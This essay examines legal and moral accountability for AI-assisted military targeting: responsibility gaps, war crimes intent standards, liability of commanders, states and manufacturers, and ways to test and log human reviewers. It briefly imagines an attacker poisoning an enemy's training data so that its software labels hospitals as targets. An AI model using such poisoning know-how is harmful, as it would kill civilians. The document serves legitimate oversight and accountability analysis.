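But sharing responsibility can mean two different things. If five officers each skip a check that would have stopped an attack, each is fully to blame for skipping it, and the others' carelessness is no excuse. If each officer reasonably believes that another has made the check, none of them may deserve much blame, even though the attack was wrong and easy to prevent. The responsibility then falls on whoever divided up the work, but there may be no such person in an organisation that has grown piece by piece, adding new software to old procedures.

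*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this difficulty "the problem of many hands". Schulzke is right that a chain of command includes many people who might be responsible, but it does not guarantee that any of them meets the conditions of control and knowledge.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what an organisation would need for someone to be responsible. They treat the people and machines as one decision-making system and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

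The first is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. If there are children at a target, the system must register them, and it must not report any when there are none. A system can fail this condition even if it has been right so far. They describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and did so very well. Someone then noticed that it was relying on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, and the program was tracking the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

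The second condition is tracing. The system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and who can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

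One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, which creates a responsibility gap. Something similar may have happened before Minab, when Maven's users and its maker had different ideas of who would catch stale intelligence.

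They also use this condition against the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching an autonomous weapon. Procedures can require a general to understand the weapon without ensuring that she does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what she would have to assess, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

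The reviewer who has 72 seconds for each nomination would probably approve an attack on a clinic that the software had labelled a headquarters. Her cell catches 16 of the 400 wrong nominations it receives each day, so the attack would go ahead in 96% of such cases. Reviewers and software together therefore fail to track the most important reason against attacking. Tracing to the reviewer also fails because, although she knows that people will blame her for a wrongful strike, she cannot tell from a label how often the software mistakes a clinic for a headquarters.

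The strikes may trace to someone else. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system must follow, so a system that responds to a general's wish for as many strikes as possible can meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the uncomfortable consequence that a weapon is under meaningful human control if a commander uses it knowing that it cannot comply with the law, and it does what he wants. The attack is still wrong, and the commander is plainly to blame. A general who sends 4,000 nominations a day to eight reviewers, and understands what they can do in 72 seconds, is in much the same position. But if he thinks they catch most mistakes, while they think he has accepted the risk, perhaps no one satisfies the tracing condition.

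The reviewer may also bear some blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots must check beforehand whether the systems on board will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such a check possible. A reviewer could similarly ask at the start of her shift whether she will have time to verify anything. If she sees that she won't and says nothing, her silence makes her partly responsible for what follows. She is less responsible than the drunk driver, because a captain has much less control over the length of the queue than a driver has over her drinking.

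### Blaming the nearest person

In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves blame for a wrong. In practice, people may blame someone anyway. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Blaming the operator damages their reputation but protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the driver.

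One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the flying to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring computers. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The cockpit controls allowed two pilots to push in opposite directions without either feeling what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

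The pilots did make a fatal mistake. Elish complains that American news reports concentrated on it, although the French investigation also faulted the training and the way the aircraft's systems gave feedback. Airbus had known that ice could block the sensors and had started to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. For decades, American rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, even though computers now do most of the flying.

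In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver glancing down just before the impact. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary federal report found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

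Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. She thinks crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised accident.

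Her evidence is a set of case studies she selected, mostly ones covered by the American press. They show that operators can take more than their share of blame, but not how often this happens or how much of the blame is due to automation. To measure automation's effect on blame, researchers would have to describe the same accident to different people, varying how much of the work the machine did, and compare how harshly they judged the operator.

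Armed forces also have reasons to protect their operators. Central Command's investigation cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado of negligence, and the United States has not publicly named anyone as responsible for the strike on Minab. A military reviewer might therefore be safe from blame until a legislature or a court insists on holding someone responsible, and then be the easiest person to identify.

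### Responsibility without power

A human judgement requirement can expose a reviewer to blame without giving her control. Suppose a rule states that a named officer must approve every attack, and the army appoints a captain. Her screen gives no dates for the evidence, she has 72 seconds per nomination, and her colonel overrules most of her refusals. When a strike kills a family, the army can point to her signature, even though control stayed with the people who chose the software, the staffing and the pace.

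Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, says that a commander has authority, responsibility and accountability. The captain has been left with only the last two. This is unfair to her, and it makes further wrongful attacks more likely, because the general who set the pace has little reason to slow it down if she takes the blame.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could agree in advance to answer for a machine's behaviour, in return for the social prestige of the position. This would give victims' relatives a named person to hold responsible, and the agreement would carry some moral weight if the person were free to decline. But agreeing to take the blame does not give anyone control over the machine. The proposal also does not fit a captain who is rostered onto the night shift, because she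 has made no such agreement and her job brings little prestige.

The proposal suits the general better. He has the rank to reduce the number of nominations, add reviewers, or refuse to run the system until he has enough reviewers. If he answers for the conditions the captain works under, it becomes fair to ask her to answer for her own decisions. A captain who has half an hour, evidence marked with its date, and superiors who respect her refusals deserves the blame if she still approves a strike on a clinic without looking at the file.

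## Who is legally liable

A captain who approves a strike without looking at the evidence may deserve blame, but a court can convict her only if a law covers what she did and a prosecutor can prove it. Suppose a decision-support system labels a house an enemy headquarters, with a confidence score of 94%. The captain looks at the screen for 20 seconds and approves the strike. A missile destroys the house, which was never a headquarters, and kills nine members of a family.

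Courts have almost no experience of such cases. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Lawyers must work out how rules written for other cases would apply to the captain, her general, their government and the company that made the software.

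### What a war crimes prosecutor must prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. Article 30, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She knows of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists.

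*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) applies these rules to an operator who approves a machine's wrong target. The prosecutor would have to show that the captain directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that she intended to attack civilians. Even the first point is open to argument. Bo cites Paola Gaeta, a specialist in international criminal law, who doubts whether an attack caused by a software failure is legally the user's act. But the case would probably fail on the last point. The captain thought the house was a headquarters, so she did not know she was attacking civilians and could hardly have intended to.

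In the cases of Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, two Congolese militia leaders, ICC judges accepted that the indiscriminate nature of an attack can be evidence of intent to attack civilians. The defendant must still have known that there were civilians in the area. If the captain had approved every house in a street as a target, knowing that families lived there, a court might infer that she meant to hit the families, but it could hardly infer this from her approval of one house labelled as military.

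Another suggestion, from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, is to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The captain would be wilfully blind if she realised the house was very probably a home and left the file closed so that she could later deny knowing. The ICC has not adopted this reading in any ruling, according to Coco. A prosecutor might still fail to prove that she intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

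The result is stranger if the headquarters was real and the nine dead lived next door. The Rome Statute makes it a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A footnote in the court's official list of the elements of each crime requires the attacker to have judged the harm excessive. A captain who never thought about the neighbours could not be guilty of this crime, even though an officer who judged the nine deaths excessive and attacked anyway could be.

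### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless person foresees a risk and takes it without a good enough reason. Many European legal systems have a related standard, dolus eventualis, which covers a person who foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. If either were enough for a war crime, it would matter a great deal whether the captain knew that one nomination in ten was wrong. The Lieber Institute cites the same 10% error rate from the disputed reports about Lavender in Gaza. An officer who knew that figure and approved a bombing after 20 seconds would find it hard to claim that she hadn't foreseen the risk.

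The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s, accepted the lower standard of recklessness. Additional Protocol I prohibits "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack, and the ICRC interprets that word in its commentary as including recklessness. The tribunal followed this interpretation in its judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. According to a 2013 judgment quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the intent required for this crime includes dolus eventualis but excludes negligence.

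One passage of the Galić trial judgment seems to set an even lower standard. It requires proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the people attacked were civilians, which sounds like negligence. But according to the same collection, where a person's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have taken him for a combatant. The captain's lawyer would cite the label and the 94% to argue that a reasonable person could have.

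The ICC has been stricter. In an early decision on the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, its judges required near certainty and ruled out dolus eventualis. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court confirmed this approach in Katanga's case. Whether recklessness is enough remains an open question outside the ICC, and *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021), which examines the claim that it is, describes the issues as unsettled.

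In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued that a lower standard would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. But she concluded that most cases of people working with machines would not meet even this standard, because the technology changes what the people involved are aware of. For example, the captain may know that the software sometimes makes mistakes but not suspect that it has made one about this house.

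### Honest mistakes

Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a person whose mistake about the facts means that she lacked the required state of mind. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although a court may not believe that a very unreasonable mistake was honest. Someone who attacks a family she mistook for headquarters staff has a defence, but someone who thinks she is attacking one civilian and hits another does not, because she still intended to attack a civilian.

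Automation bias can therefore work as a defence. A captain who trusts the software completely is safer from conviction than a colleague who doubts it and approves anyway. Complete trust may protect her even where recklessness is enough to convict, because she was not aware of the risk. It would not protect her from a charge of negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person in her position would have noticed. The table shows how she would probably fare under each standard.

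| What the captain thought | Intent and knowledge (ICC) | Recklessness (ICTY) | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew it was a family's home | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She suspected it was a home and approved anyway | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| She trusted the label when a careful officer would have checked | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| She checked carefully and the evidence misled her | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

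Most of the hurried approvals that worry critics of these systems fall in the third row. International criminal law generally does not punish negligence in attacks, so the officers in that row would go free.

A reviewer who can only veto an attack is harder still to convict, because she has only failed to intervene. Some legal systems treat a failure to act as an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. But *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) points out that this rule seems to apply only to crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines its crime by the resulting death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute defines its crimes by the conduct of directing or launching an attack. A reviewer who let the time for a veto run out may therefore not have committed a crime under the Rome Statute.

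Sometimes a person outside the targeting cell has the intent that its members lack. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a cyber specialist who wants the enemy to kill civilians and lose support abroad, so he corrupts its training data to make its software mistake hospitals for military targets. He could be guilty of attacking civilians if a court accepted that corrupting the data was an attack, but the officers who trusted the software would not be guilty.

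### Whether the general is liable

The captain's general ordered her cell to clear 4,000 nominations a day with eight reviewers. Command responsibility seems the obvious way to hold him liable, because it has a lower mental threshold. Under Article 28, as Public.Law reproduces it, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them or to have them investigated and punished. A general who learns of a crime only afterwards can be liable for doing nothing about it. Lawyers disagree about whether his failure must also have helped to cause the crime.

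Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, because it is not a person and cannot form an intent. Nor is it a subordinate, since the commander controls it as he would a gun. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed that "crime" should mean only a prohibited act, whether or not whoever or whatever committed it was capable of guilt, so that a commander could be liable for what a machine did. Coco finds the idea somewhat appealing but notes that no court has adopted it, and that it depends on treating command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting one's duty, which many lawyers dispute.

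Unlike the software, the captain is a subordinate who can commit crimes. If she knew the house was a home and approved the strike, and the general should have known that his reviewers were approving such strikes, he could be convicted along with her. If she only suspected it was a home, his liability depends on how the dispute about recklessness is resolved. If she honestly trusted what the screen showed, she committed no crime and he is not liable under Article 28, even though his orders left her 72 seconds per target. This rule gives a cynical general a reason to prefer reviewers who never doubt the software.

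A prosecutor could instead charge the general with directing the attacks himself. Coco discusses a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants but dismisses the concern because he is under pressure to get results. He deploys the weapon in a city, where it destroys a school. Where recklessness is enough for a conviction, that general could be guilty as a principal, even if no subordinate is guilty.

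The general might also be liable under the ICC's stricter standard if he knows the figures. At 4,000 nominations a day, the hypothetical cell approves 384 wrong ones, so a general who has read the figures is practically certain that some of the day's strikes will hit civilians. Some lawyers would infer intent from that certainty, because the deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He could avoid this argument by never asking for the figures. If he does know them, his lawyer would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that he had good reason to think each one was about 90% likely to be right. Both arguments are reasonable, and it would take a real case to decide between them.

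### Discipline and the Kunduz hospital

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the ICC, so a reviewer in either country's forces is more likely to be judged under that country's own military law. That law includes offences that do not require intent to harm anyone. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, a service member commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty that she knew or reasonably should have known she had. The prosecutor would not have to prove what the captain believed about the house, but would have to identify a duty she neglected. If her unit's procedure only told her to confirm that the screen showed a military label, she did everything it required.

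The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how such cases can end when people make all the decisions. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital, which was run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew was supposed to hit a nearby building that Taliban fighters had overrun, according to Mother Jones' *Pentagon Will Not Prosecute Troops Involved Bombing Afghan Hospital* (2016). UNHCR's *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* reports that the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew did not know they were firing at it, and the aircraft's satellite radio had failed. Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016) reports that one crew member had identified the right building before the aircraft was redirected to the hospital.

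The ground commander who authorised the hospital strike justified it as self-defence. Investigators called the strike "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist" (PBS, *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*). They also found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But US Central Command said these failures were not a war crime, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

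The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. WTVR's *16 punished for fatal bombing error* (2016) lists the penalties as suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. These measures can end a career, but nobody faced a court-martial and the Pentagon did not publish the names. A critic quoted by Mother Jones said the outcome was unlikely to deter future violations.

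The reasoning about intent would also apply to the captain. She too did not know what she was attacking, and she could add that a machine had identified the target as a headquarters. Kunduz also supports an argument by the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo's 2025 article replies. Heller points out that human soldiers who make honest mistakes already go unpunished, so autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave more mistakes unpunished. He expects them to leave fewer, because he thinks they will identify targets better than people do.

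Bo answers that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable, and that people and machines cannot be compared so neatly because most armies combine them. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties felt pressured by the commander, and the commander trusted the estimate. Software gives both of them something else to blame. Heller is right that a fair comparison has to include human error, but even a smaller gap would leave the family of nine with no one to hold accountable.

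Legislators could narrow the gap by criminalising negligence in targeting. Coco notes that definitions of negligence differ. Under English law, a person is negligent if they fall below the standard of a reasonable person by taking an unjustifiable risk. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, requires a "gross deviation" from that standard, which might spare a captain who was only as careless as her colleagues. Coco suggests shorter sentences for this offence, since a negligent officer is less to blame than one who meant to kill. He also raises strict liability as an option, which requires no proof of fault, but convicting a captain who checked everything properly would be hard to justify.

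### What the state owes

The surviving relatives could try to hold the government responsible instead. A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, so nobody has to find a guilty individual or prove criminal intent. If the attack broke one of the state's obligations, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, the state must make reparation. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike found that the United States had broken its obligations, without naming a guilty officer.

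The deaths do not prove a breach. *The Conduct of Hostilities Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability* explains that compliance depends on the attacker's judgement in the circumstances at the time, not on the attack's results. If the captain had checked the house properly and the evidence had still misled her, the state might owe nothing. Spending twenty seconds on a target that could have waited until the next day looks much more like a breach. But the relatives would struggle to find a court to hear their case. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually grant foreign governments immunity for what their forces do in war.

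Governments sometimes pay anyway. After the Kunduz hospital airstrike, the United States provided $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital and paid between $3,000 and $6,000 each for about 170 people killed, injured or otherwise affected, Stars and Stripes reported. The US government decided whether to pay and how much.

In *War Torts* (2022), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes making such payments mandatory. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. As Bo quotes her, the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap", partly because nobody owes anything for civilian deaths in a lawful attack. Under her proposal, states would pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. Relatives would have to show that the missile killed their family, but not what the captain knew or whether she was careless.

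Even modest payments could change how an army staffs its reviews. The eight reviewers in the invented cell let through 24 wrong nominations out of 400 a day. If each resulting attack harmed one person and the army owed $6,000 per victim, it would pay $144,000 a day. Twelve more reviewers would cost far less and allow a 30-minute check of every nomination. This incentive works only if somebody counts the victims, and an army that has to pay for dead civilians has a new reason to record them as fighters. A government could also fairly object to paying for lawful strikes on an enemy who hides among civilians. Crootof's scheme would compensate victims better than any criminal trial, but they would not learn from it who had approved the strike.

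### Suing the manufacturer

If the software was defective, an ICC prosecutor could charge an engineer or an executive but not the company that made it, because the court can try only individuals. An engineer or executive whose work contributed substantially to a crime might be guilty of aiding it. The Rome Statute also requires that they acted for the purpose of helping the crime, although other tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough. Under either standard there has to be a crime to aid, and the captain's honest mistake isn't one. Coco adds that weapons manufacturers do not normally owe a duty of care to the forces that use their products or to the people those products may kill. He therefore thinks companies are unlikely to face criminal liability unless someone programmed the weapon with intent or recklessness.

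Civil courts have been just as unpromising, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and several companies that had helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to those against whom the military directs authorised force. A 1988 Supreme Court ruling also shields a contractor from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers only it knew about.

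Even if a court let the family's relatives sue, they would have to prove that a defect in the software caused the deaths. The company could blame the army's old data, as Palantir did after Minab, and the army could blame the captain. Bo also quotes Crootof's observation that errors in data, equipment and communication compound one another, and adds that when nobody can explain how a system reached its output, it may be impossible to establish what caused the harm.

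There are good reasons for some of this protection. Few companies would supply an army if every victim of a war could sue them, and an army that ignores a clear warning about its software should bear the cost itself. But the protection is hard to defend when a company has hidden a known error rate from its customer.

### The principle and the proof

The United States maintains that existing law already covers these questions of liability. Its diplomats in Geneva argue that the people who command, operate, design and approve weapons remain accountable. The principle is sound because under it a general can't defend himself in court by blaming the computer, and everyone in the chain knows they may have to answer for an attack.

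The American position that people remain responsible does not supply the proof that a court needs. A judge who accepts it still has to ask which person is responsible, for which offence, and what that person knew. The captain can agree with the position and still be acquitted of a war crime because she honestly believed the label. The general can agree with it too and point out that nobody under his command committed a crime. At Kunduz, where no machine made it unclear who had decided, the same body of law led to reprimands rather than convictions.

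The principle also does not specify what the captain must do in her 20 seconds. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian army's professional development website, describes a commander with the same problem. A system supplied by an ally recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. The commander has to improvise a procedure because published Australian doctrine does not state which standard applies. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck. If it had killed a family, a prosecutor would have had no written procedure to judge the commander's conduct against.

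### A duty precise enough to charge

The Cove article proposes procedures specific enough that someone could violate them. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander must acknowledge each before authorising the strike. In another, the legal officer asks whether the force can verify the target without relying on the AI. These are drafts for units to adapt, so they do not bind anyone yet.

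Suppose the captain's army turned the second idea into an order. Before approving a strike on a building, a reviewer must open an image less than a week old and one source the software did not use. If she cannot, she must reject the nomination. The captain approves a strike on the house without opening either. The prosecutor now has to prove that the order applied to her, that she knew or should have known of it, and that she did not follow it. If the system keeps a reliable log, that might take an afternoon. Her honest belief that the house was a headquarters is no longer a defence, because the charge is that she skipped the required checks. She would have breached the order even if the house were a headquarters, so the army could act on the breach before anyone died.

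A duty to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to support criminal liability, because people must be able to know in advance what a criminal rule forbids. Two honest officers could disagree about whether 20 seconds of review was appropriate, but not about whether the captain had opened the image.

Disobeying an order to open the image is a much less grave offence than killing civilians and would carry a lighter sentence, which the victims' relatives might find insulting. A reviewer could also obey the order by opening the image without looking at it. A precise duty takes away the excuse that there was nothing to charge, but commanders can still choose not to prosecute. Investigators at Kunduz found that people had broken the rules of engagement, yet nobody faced a court-martial.

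The captain's one good defence would be that she could not have opened two sources in 72 seconds. The order should therefore also forbid the general to send a cell more nominations than it has time to check. Her cell has time to check 160 a day. A general who demanded 4,000 would have broken the rule before any nominations appeared, and his own order and the duty roster would be enough to prove it.

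## How judgement could be tested, recorded and enforced

A log can prove that an officer opened the image before she approved a strike, but not that she would have noticed a playground in it. An army that wants to know whether its reviewers stop wrong attacks has to measure how many they stop. The share of proposed targets that reviewers reject is the easiest figure to collect, but it is very weak evidence of how well they do this.

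### What a rejection rate hides

Suppose two targeting cells each receive 400 nominations a day and reject four. In the northern cell, the software is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewers reject exactly the four wrong nominations. In the southern cell, the software is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewers reject four of the 40 wrong nominations and approve the other 36. Both cells report a rejection rate of 1%, although the northern reviewers make no mistakes and the southern reviewers catch a tenth of the errors. A cell that rejected four sound nominations and no wrong ones would report the same rate.

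Changes in the rejection rate are just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the software may have improved or the reviewers may be tired. A commander who set a minimum rate would make it even harder to interpret, because reviewers could reach the minimum by rejecting targets at random. Only an extreme rate is informative. Reviewers who rejected none of 10,000 nominations did their job only if the software made no mistakes.

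### Planting false nominations

An army can get a better measure by adding nominations it knows are false. A test team picks a building it knows is a school and gives it the label and confidence score the software would give a headquarters. The nomination joins the queue on an ordinary shift. The team records whether the reviewer rejects it, and if she approves it, the system withdraws it before it reaches anyone who could attack. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of guns and bombs into the X-ray pictures of real bags.

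Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted nominations, or 80%. Because the sample is small, the cell's true catch rate could be higher or lower, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the cell receives 40 wrong nominations a day, about 13 would get through at the lower rate and four or five at the higher one. With only ten planted nominations and eight catches, the interval would run from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use.

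Fifty planted nominations also come to only about six for each of the eight reviewers, so a reviewer who missed three might be careless or just unlucky. The test is better suited to measuring how working conditions affect a whole cell. If its reviewers caught 45 of the 50 planted nominations when they had 160 nominations a day, but only 20 when they had 400, chance could hardly explain the difference, and the general could not blame it on a single reviewer.

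A cell could score perfectly by rejecting every nomination, so the team should also plant nominations it knows are correct and count how many the reviewers reject.

The test only works if reviewers cannot recognise the planted nominations. They might notice that a planted file has no history, or that nobody ever assigns an aircraft to the target. They would then catch every planted nomination and still miss the software's real mistakes. The team can make the planted nominations harder to recognise by copying real ones that later turned out to be wrong. It can tell reviewers that tests take place, provided they run all year, because a test in one announced week would only measure how reviewers work when they know someone is watching. Reviewers who know that any nomination might be planted may also check every one more carefully, which would benefit the army.

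A commander could also get a good score by planting obvious mistakes. The catch rate applies only to the kinds of error in the test, so someone outside the commander's control should choose the errors and include hard cases, such as a building whose military label was correct ten years ago but is now wrong. The team should put the false label only in the reviewer's queue, not in the intelligence databases. A reviewer who consults another source can then discover the truth, and no false entry is left to mislead someone else.

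The test would take up little of the cell's time. The team would plant 50 false nominations over ten days, at five a day. Checking each for 30 minutes would take 25 of the 800 hours that the cell works in that period, or about 3%, and a few real targets would wait longer as a result.

The more serious danger is that the withdrawal of a planted nomination could fail, perhaps because someone had copied the coordinates into a message, and the army could then bomb a building it had picked because it was a school. A no-strike list would not be enough to prevent this, since the hospital bombed in Kunduz was on one. An army would need at least two separate barriers between a planted nomination and a weapon, and would do well to try the method in exercises before using it in a war.

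It is unclear whether any armed force tests its targeting staff this way. Directive 3000.09 does not require this or any other measurement of how many errors reviewers catch. An armed force that ran such tests would have a fair reason to keep the details secret, because an enemy who knew which mistakes reviewers tend to miss could try to cause those mistakes. Publishing only the overall share of errors caught would reveal much less, especially after a six-month delay.

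### Records of a single decision

Planted nominations measure a cell's work in general, but after a wrongful attack an investigator has to reconstruct one particular decision. A record with only a name and a time is not enough for that.

| What the investigator asks | Record that would help | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewer see? | A copy of the screen at the moment of approval, with dates, warnings and software version | Whether she read it |
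| How long did she have? | The times at which she opened and approved the nomination, and the length of the queue | Whether she was concentrating |
| What did she check? | The files she opened, her searches and her requests for new images | Conversations outside the system |
| Why did she approve? | A reason written before the strike, with the evidence attached | Whether it was her real reason |

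The system has to save a copy of what the reviewer saw on screen during the review, because databases change. If someone corrected a school's record the day after a strike, an investigator who looked it up a week later would find no mistake. The log should also record the length of the queue, so that investigators can trace a reviewer's haste to whoever caused it. For the same reason, it should include every refusal that a superior overruled. Another office should hold a copy of the log that the unit under investigation cannot edit.

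Software can collect most of this without taking any of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer has to write the reason. At two minutes each, 400 reasons would take a sixth of the cell's working day, so an army might ask for them only when the target is a person or a building where civilians may be.

Reviewers who know that the system logs everything may open each file just to be seen opening it. Planted nominations would expose that habit, because a reviewer who opens images without looking at them will not notice the school. The log would also help to explain a low catch rate, for example by showing that reviewers who missed the school had not opened the recent image.

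### Draft procedures from Australia

The article on The Cove about a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike offers five draft procedures that units could adapt. In one, the commander acknowledges aloud the confidence score and the origin of the data. Another puts a warning flag on nominations from a recently updated model, a partner's system or a system with training data of unknown origin. The flag changes what the staff must document and whether they must review the strike afterwards, but it does not stop the strike.

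A "second pair of eyes" rule would require another officer's agreement above a threshold that the unit sets, such as a given probability of civilian harm. The unit would also limit the delay this officer could cause. After each strike that began with an AI recommendation, the unit would record the model, its confidence, the checks staff made and any flags. Higher headquarters would collect these records and use them to improve doctrine.

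The remaining procedure is a script of five questions for the legal officer. The officer asks whether the force can verify the target without the AI, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules allow the strike regardless of the partner's standard. The last question is what the commander would ask if they had ten more seconds. This is clever because the commander has to name what is still unknown, which is a reason to wait if the strike can be delayed.

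But the legal officer in the article's own scenario has 30 seconds, or six seconds for each question. The officer can get a "yes" in that time but can't find out whether it is true. The review afterwards covers only strikes, so it would not record a wrong nomination that someone stopped. None of the five procedures measures how often commanders catch errors. Still, the procedures would give an investigator far more evidence than a signature, and a unit could try them in its next exercise without waiting for new doctrine.

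### Reviews before a weapon enters service

The main American checks come much earlier. Under the Department of Defense's directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must do so before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

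Before development, the officials verify that the design can allow appropriate human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there are plans to test it. Before fielding, they verify that the controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" that judgement. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Officials could take "demonstrated" as grounds to ask how many errors operators had caught in trials, but the directive does not require them to.

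Many weapons are exempt from senior review. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as those supervised weapons target equipment rather than people. The 2023 revision extended it to supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies could therefore have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and could fight enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, if it wandered near them.

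The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". This is reasonable, since an army might suddenly need a weapon to survive, but the directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had qualified, or those that did had received waivers. When campaigners asked about the process in 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon.

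Lawyers also review weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but the directive requires legal reviews when the armed services buy or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These reviews can stop a weapon that nobody could aim at a lawful target. They can do little to prevent rushed targeting decisions, because a lawyer who examines a system before purchase does not know how many target nominations commanders will send to each reviewer.

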